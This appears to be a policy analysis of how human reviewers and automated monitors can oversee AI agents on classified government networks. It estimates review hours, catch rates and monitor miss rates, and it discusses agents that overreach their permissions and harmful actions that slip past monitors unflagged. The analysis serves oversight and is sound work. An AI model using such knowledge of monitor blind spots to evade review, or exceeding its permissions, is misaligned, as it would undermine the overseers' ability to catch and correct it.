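Reversible actions can wait for review, so one reviewer can handle all the flags from a task together. Suppose the 500 flags come from 200 tasks, and a reviewer needs five minutes to understand each task and ten for each flag. The total is 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours, a fifth less than before. But an agent may build on its own mistake before anyone reviews it. If it quotes the misplaced messages in a draft and an analyst copies the draft into another report, emptying the original folder no longer undoes the mistake.

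Experienced users of Anthropic's agent have moved in this direction on their own. They let it run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic concludes that oversight depends on being able to step in when it matters. That is reasonable for a programmer watching a project on screen, but a reviewer who opens the log the next morning is less able to step in in time.

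Government precedents exist for both kinds of review. The Justice Department audits the FBI's Section 702 searches after they happen. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) sets a higher tier of review for critical code by requiring a person to approve AI-generated changes to it. But according to MeriTalk, the instruction also requires all other AI-generated code to go through the same or similar review as code that people write.

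### Random samples

None of these measures addresses the monitor's blind spots. To look for them, the team could spend a tenth of its time, enough for 16 audits a day, on randomly chosen actions that the monitor didn't flag.

Auditing a sample of unflagged actions is a poor way to catch a single harmful one. In 250 working days the team would audit 4,000 unflagged actions. If it found no harm in any of them, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.075% of unflagged actions are harmful. With 49,500 unflagged actions a day, there could still be up to about 37 harmful ones daily.

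Sampling is much better at exposing common failures than rare ones. If the monitor misses a kind of misplaced file that turns up in one of every 200 unflagged actions, the team should expect to find one within about 13 working days. Sampling whole tasks would probably work better than sampling single actions, because a reviewer who reads the full log might notice that part of it is missing.

Reviewing random samples takes four hours a day, which lowers the chance of catching a flagged harmful action from 23% to 21%. The samples also make harmful actions even rarer in the queue, so the agency should mix in planted test items. The State Department has similarly used random checks to test its declassification software.

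### Sharing reviewers across compartments

Reviewers with access to more than one compartment can move to wherever the flags are. How much this helps depends on how overloaded the team is. At 500 flags a day, divided among five compartments as unevenly as in the earlier example, even the two compartments with the fewest flags would produce about 31 each. A pair of reviewers can check only 32 a day, so they would have almost no time to help elsewhere.

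Sharing becomes useful once other measures have cut the flags to about 160 a day. At that load, the six extra admissions in the earlier example are worth 13 hours a day. Admitting everyone to everything would take 50 admissions instead of 16 and add only four more audits, too few to justify the leak risk that each admission adds.

The government already shares security staff between agencies to some extent. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) lets the NSA provide cybersecurity services on request to agencies that run national security systems, which include classified networks. The NSA can also examine these systems for weaknesses after telling the owner's chief information officer. A shared team of AI reviewers could work similarly, but the memorandum is about cybersecurity and doesn't give anyone access to compartmented information.

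AI agents may cross the boundaries between compartments before reviewers do. In its June 5 memorandum on AI, the White House told defense and intelligence agencies to start joint exchanges of AI data and models that users can reach from several separate networks. If one model serves many compartments, a fault in it could produce flags in all of them at once.

### Reviewers from the company

Engineers from the company that built the agent know how it tends to fail, so they may need less time to work out what it was doing. OpenAI's cleared researchers and the Anthropic specialists inside the NSA are precedents, though neither company has published how much reviewing these employees do.

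Two such engineers, each auditing for four hours a day, would add 32 audits a day. They might do more good by adjusting the monitor. If they eliminated false alarms that make up a tenth of its flags, they would save the team 12.5 hours a day, more than the eight hours they could spend auditing.

The engineers' employer has an interest in finding that its product works, so someone outside the company should check some of their verdicts. The agency could also lose them suddenly. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes how contract talks between DoD and Anthropic broke down in February. Anthropic wanted to rule out the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, which essentially barred it from federal contracts, and the dispute went to court. An agency that relied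 on a company's engineers could lose them in the same week it had to switch to a model its own staff had never reviewed.

### AI systems that do the first review

An AI reviewer reads the record of each flagged action, dismisses the ones that look harmless and passes the rest to a person. It can read a long log in seconds and doesn't get tired. On a classified network it would also need access to the compartmented files, which the officials in charge of them would have to approve.

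Anthropic has published the largest comparison of an automated check with human reviewers. It paid 1,053 testers to use its coding agent in a test environment, and replaced one of the agent's requests for permission with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of them. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

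The software blocked 937 of the commands and the testers caught only six that it had missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

That result suggests that a quick human glance can't be relied on to catch the software's mistakes. But Anthropic designed the test and sells the product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. A cleared reviewer who spends 15 minutes on one flag should do far better. Backslash Security, which sells its own products, calls beating the usual human approver a low bar.

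The software's accuracy also varies widely with the test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it on invented attacks, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, the software missed 17%, according to the technology blog gu-log (2026), which summarized Anthropic's figures from March. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. The shipyard copy was also ambiguous, so 81% may be the most relevant figure here.

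Evidence from outside Anthropic is no more reassuring. In Gelbard and Hamilton's 2025 test, software missed almost 30% of Top Secret documents. Software with that miss rate will struggle to detect a Top Secret document in the wrong place.

The software is best at reducing false alarms. gu-log reports that the first stage of Anthropic's check wrongly stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions, and that a second stage cut this to 0.4%. At 50,000 ordinary actions a day, false alarms would fall from 4,250 to 200. But the second stage also raised the share of overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

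Suppose an AI reviewer passes on 100 of the 500 flags and wrongly dismisses 17% of the harmful ones. The team needs 25 hours for those 100, plus five to check 20 of the dismissed flags. The chance of catching a harmful action becomes

0.90 × 0.83 × 0.80 = 60%.

With a miss rate of 81%, it would be only 14%, which is worse than auditing 160 flags at random. The AI reviewer improves on random selection only if it passes more than 32% of the harmful flags to the team, because the team can already audit that share without it.

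The software seems to cost little to run. Anthropic describes the overhead as a small number of extra tokens per action, and stopped charging most subscribers for it in August. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* claims that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions. That figure doesn't show how many hours reviewers save, partly because fewer interruptions also lead to more code that somebody has to review. Anthropic's business customers who adopted the check submit about 25% more code changes.

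A reviewing model may also share the weaknesses of the model it checks. Even Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### The hours compared

The table shows each measure applied alone to the same starting load. The savings are assumptions, except those taken from a source named above.

| Measure | Hours to review everything sent to people | Chance of catching one harmful action |
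|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 23% |
| Narrower permissions | 90 | 31% |
| Approval for flagged irreversible actions | 125 | 72% if irreversible, 18% if not |
| Later review, grouped by task | 100 | 29% |
| 16 random samples a day | 129 | 21% |
| Reviewers shared across compartments | 125 | 23% |
| Two company engineers | 125 | 28% |
| AI first review, 17% missed | 30 | 60% |

The row for narrower permissions counts only harm that the rules don't prevent, so it understates the benefit.

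Combining these measures would fit the work within the 40 hours. If better permissions cut the flags to 350 and an AI reviewer forwards a fifth of them, people would need 17.5 hours to audit those 70. Exceptions would take another 2.5 hours, random samples four, and checks on dismissed flags five, for a total of 29. The team could use the other 11 hours to spend about 24 minutes on each flag instead of 15, which is enough time for all the remedies against reviewers deferring to the AI. About 35 of the 70 flags would come from the busiest compartment, so at least one more reviewer would need access to it.

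Removing names from records so that less-cleared people can read them could save cleared reviewers a little more time. But a team that relies this heavily on one AI reviewer depends on how often that reviewer misses problems, which nobody appears to have measured on classified work. The agency should probably have the AI and its human reviewers check the same material for a few months and compare their verdicts before letting the AI dismiss anything.

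### Does mission speed justify less review?

Some officials would accept less human review to move faster. The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a January memorandum to senior leaders and commanders. In it, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" (quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*) and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also wants the department to treat adoption rates as decisive.

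His premise is strongest in cyber defense, where an attack may be over before a person has read the first alert. It is much weaker for a report on a foreign shipyard, which can wait an hour. The need for speed is also mainly a reason not to make agents wait for approval. Auditing the log afterwards doesn't slow the mission, although it still requires people.

Inkstick objects that the strategy measures success by how fast the Department of War adopts technology, not by how well the technology works. The department's own guide to agent workflows, *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, warns that faster adoption without better governance brings teams more output and more risk. The guide relies on research into software teams, some of it only correlational, but it shows that not all of the department's staff accept the trade that Hegseth describes.

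### Should agencies deploy only what people can audit?

The more cautious position also has official support. In May, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents with the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies tell organizations to assume that AI agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency (quoted in AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*). The NSA is part of DoD, so the department has endorsed both positions.

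A strict version of this principle would let agents take only as many actions as the team can properly check. Ten reviewers can audit 160 flags a day, which is enough to cover 16,000 actions if 1% are flagged. At 100 actions per task, the agency could run 160 tasks a day instead of 500.

Each task produces one flag on average, so it needs about 15 minutes of review. If the agent saves an analyst an hour per task, the agency loses 340 hours of analysts' time a day because it is short 85 hours of reviewers' time. On those numbers it should obviously hire more reviewers, so the case for a cap depends on how strong the evidence is that it can't find them.

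A cap would also need to be paired with random samples, because an agency could otherwise meet it by setting the monitor to flag less. The cap makes the most sense for agents that can take irreversible actions or open compartmented files, and the least for agents that format slides.

### Can testing replace review?

A third group puts more weight on testing before deployment. Klare sees the administration's June directives as a turn towards caution, citing their new language on testing and evaluation. One of them, an executive order of June 2, lets developers volunteer their most advanced models for government review before release. The White House's memorandum on AI also calls for a test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money.

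Testing an agent takes relatively little reviewer time. To be about 95% confident that fewer than one action in 50,000 is harmful, an agency needs 150,000 test actions without any harm. If the monitor flags 1% of them, including any that are harmful, reviewing the flags takes 375 hours, or a little over nine days for the ten-reviewer team. The agency would have to repeat the test for every new model, and even an agent that passed could take almost one harmful action a day in the deployment of 50,000 actions a day.

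Realistic tests are harder to make. An agent's documents and permissions change after deployment even if the model doesn't, and only people with access to a compartment can write a convincing test for it. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns that certification may become uncertain once a weapon that keeps learning meets conditions its tests didn't include. The warning only partly applies to most current systems, which don't learn in that way.

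DoD's record on following up after deployment is also weak. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review in which GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but testing can't replace later review if the officials in charge don't know whether that review will happen. The division that helps teach staff the department's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

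Testing is a good reason to let an agent start work with narrow permissions, and perhaps to give its reversible actions lighter review. For compartmented files and irreversible actions, the argument for limiting agents to what people can audit is the strongest of the three.

### Who can halt an agent when the queue is full?

That limit works only if somebody can enforce it. The June memorandum on AI keeps vendors from enforcing it on their own and gives reviewers no power to stop an agent.

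The White House's cybersecurity memorandum, NSPM-12, allows intervention from outside an agency. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for these networks, can direct an agency head to take any lawful action to protect a system from a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk. The director of the NSA can issue emergency directives when the threat is substantial. A backlog of unread flags arguably counts as a risk, but both routes require senior officials to act and seem better suited to a break-in than to an ordinary heavy workload.

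So the decision will usually fall to the commander or agency head who wants the agent's work and is likely to keep the agent running. An agency could instead set an automatic limit in advance. For example, agents might lose permission to change anything once the queue exceeds one day's audits (160 flags for the ten-reviewer team) and regain it when the reviewers catch up. This resembles the rule for autonomous weapons. Anthropic's commercial coding agent has a similar limit. It goes back to asking its user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

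With a limit like this, one malfunctioning agent might fill the queue and stop all the others in the middle of an operation, so the agency should count flags separately for each agent. Commanders will also need a way to override the limit. If they have to do so in writing and state the number of unread flags, there will at least be a record of who decided to let the agents run without review.
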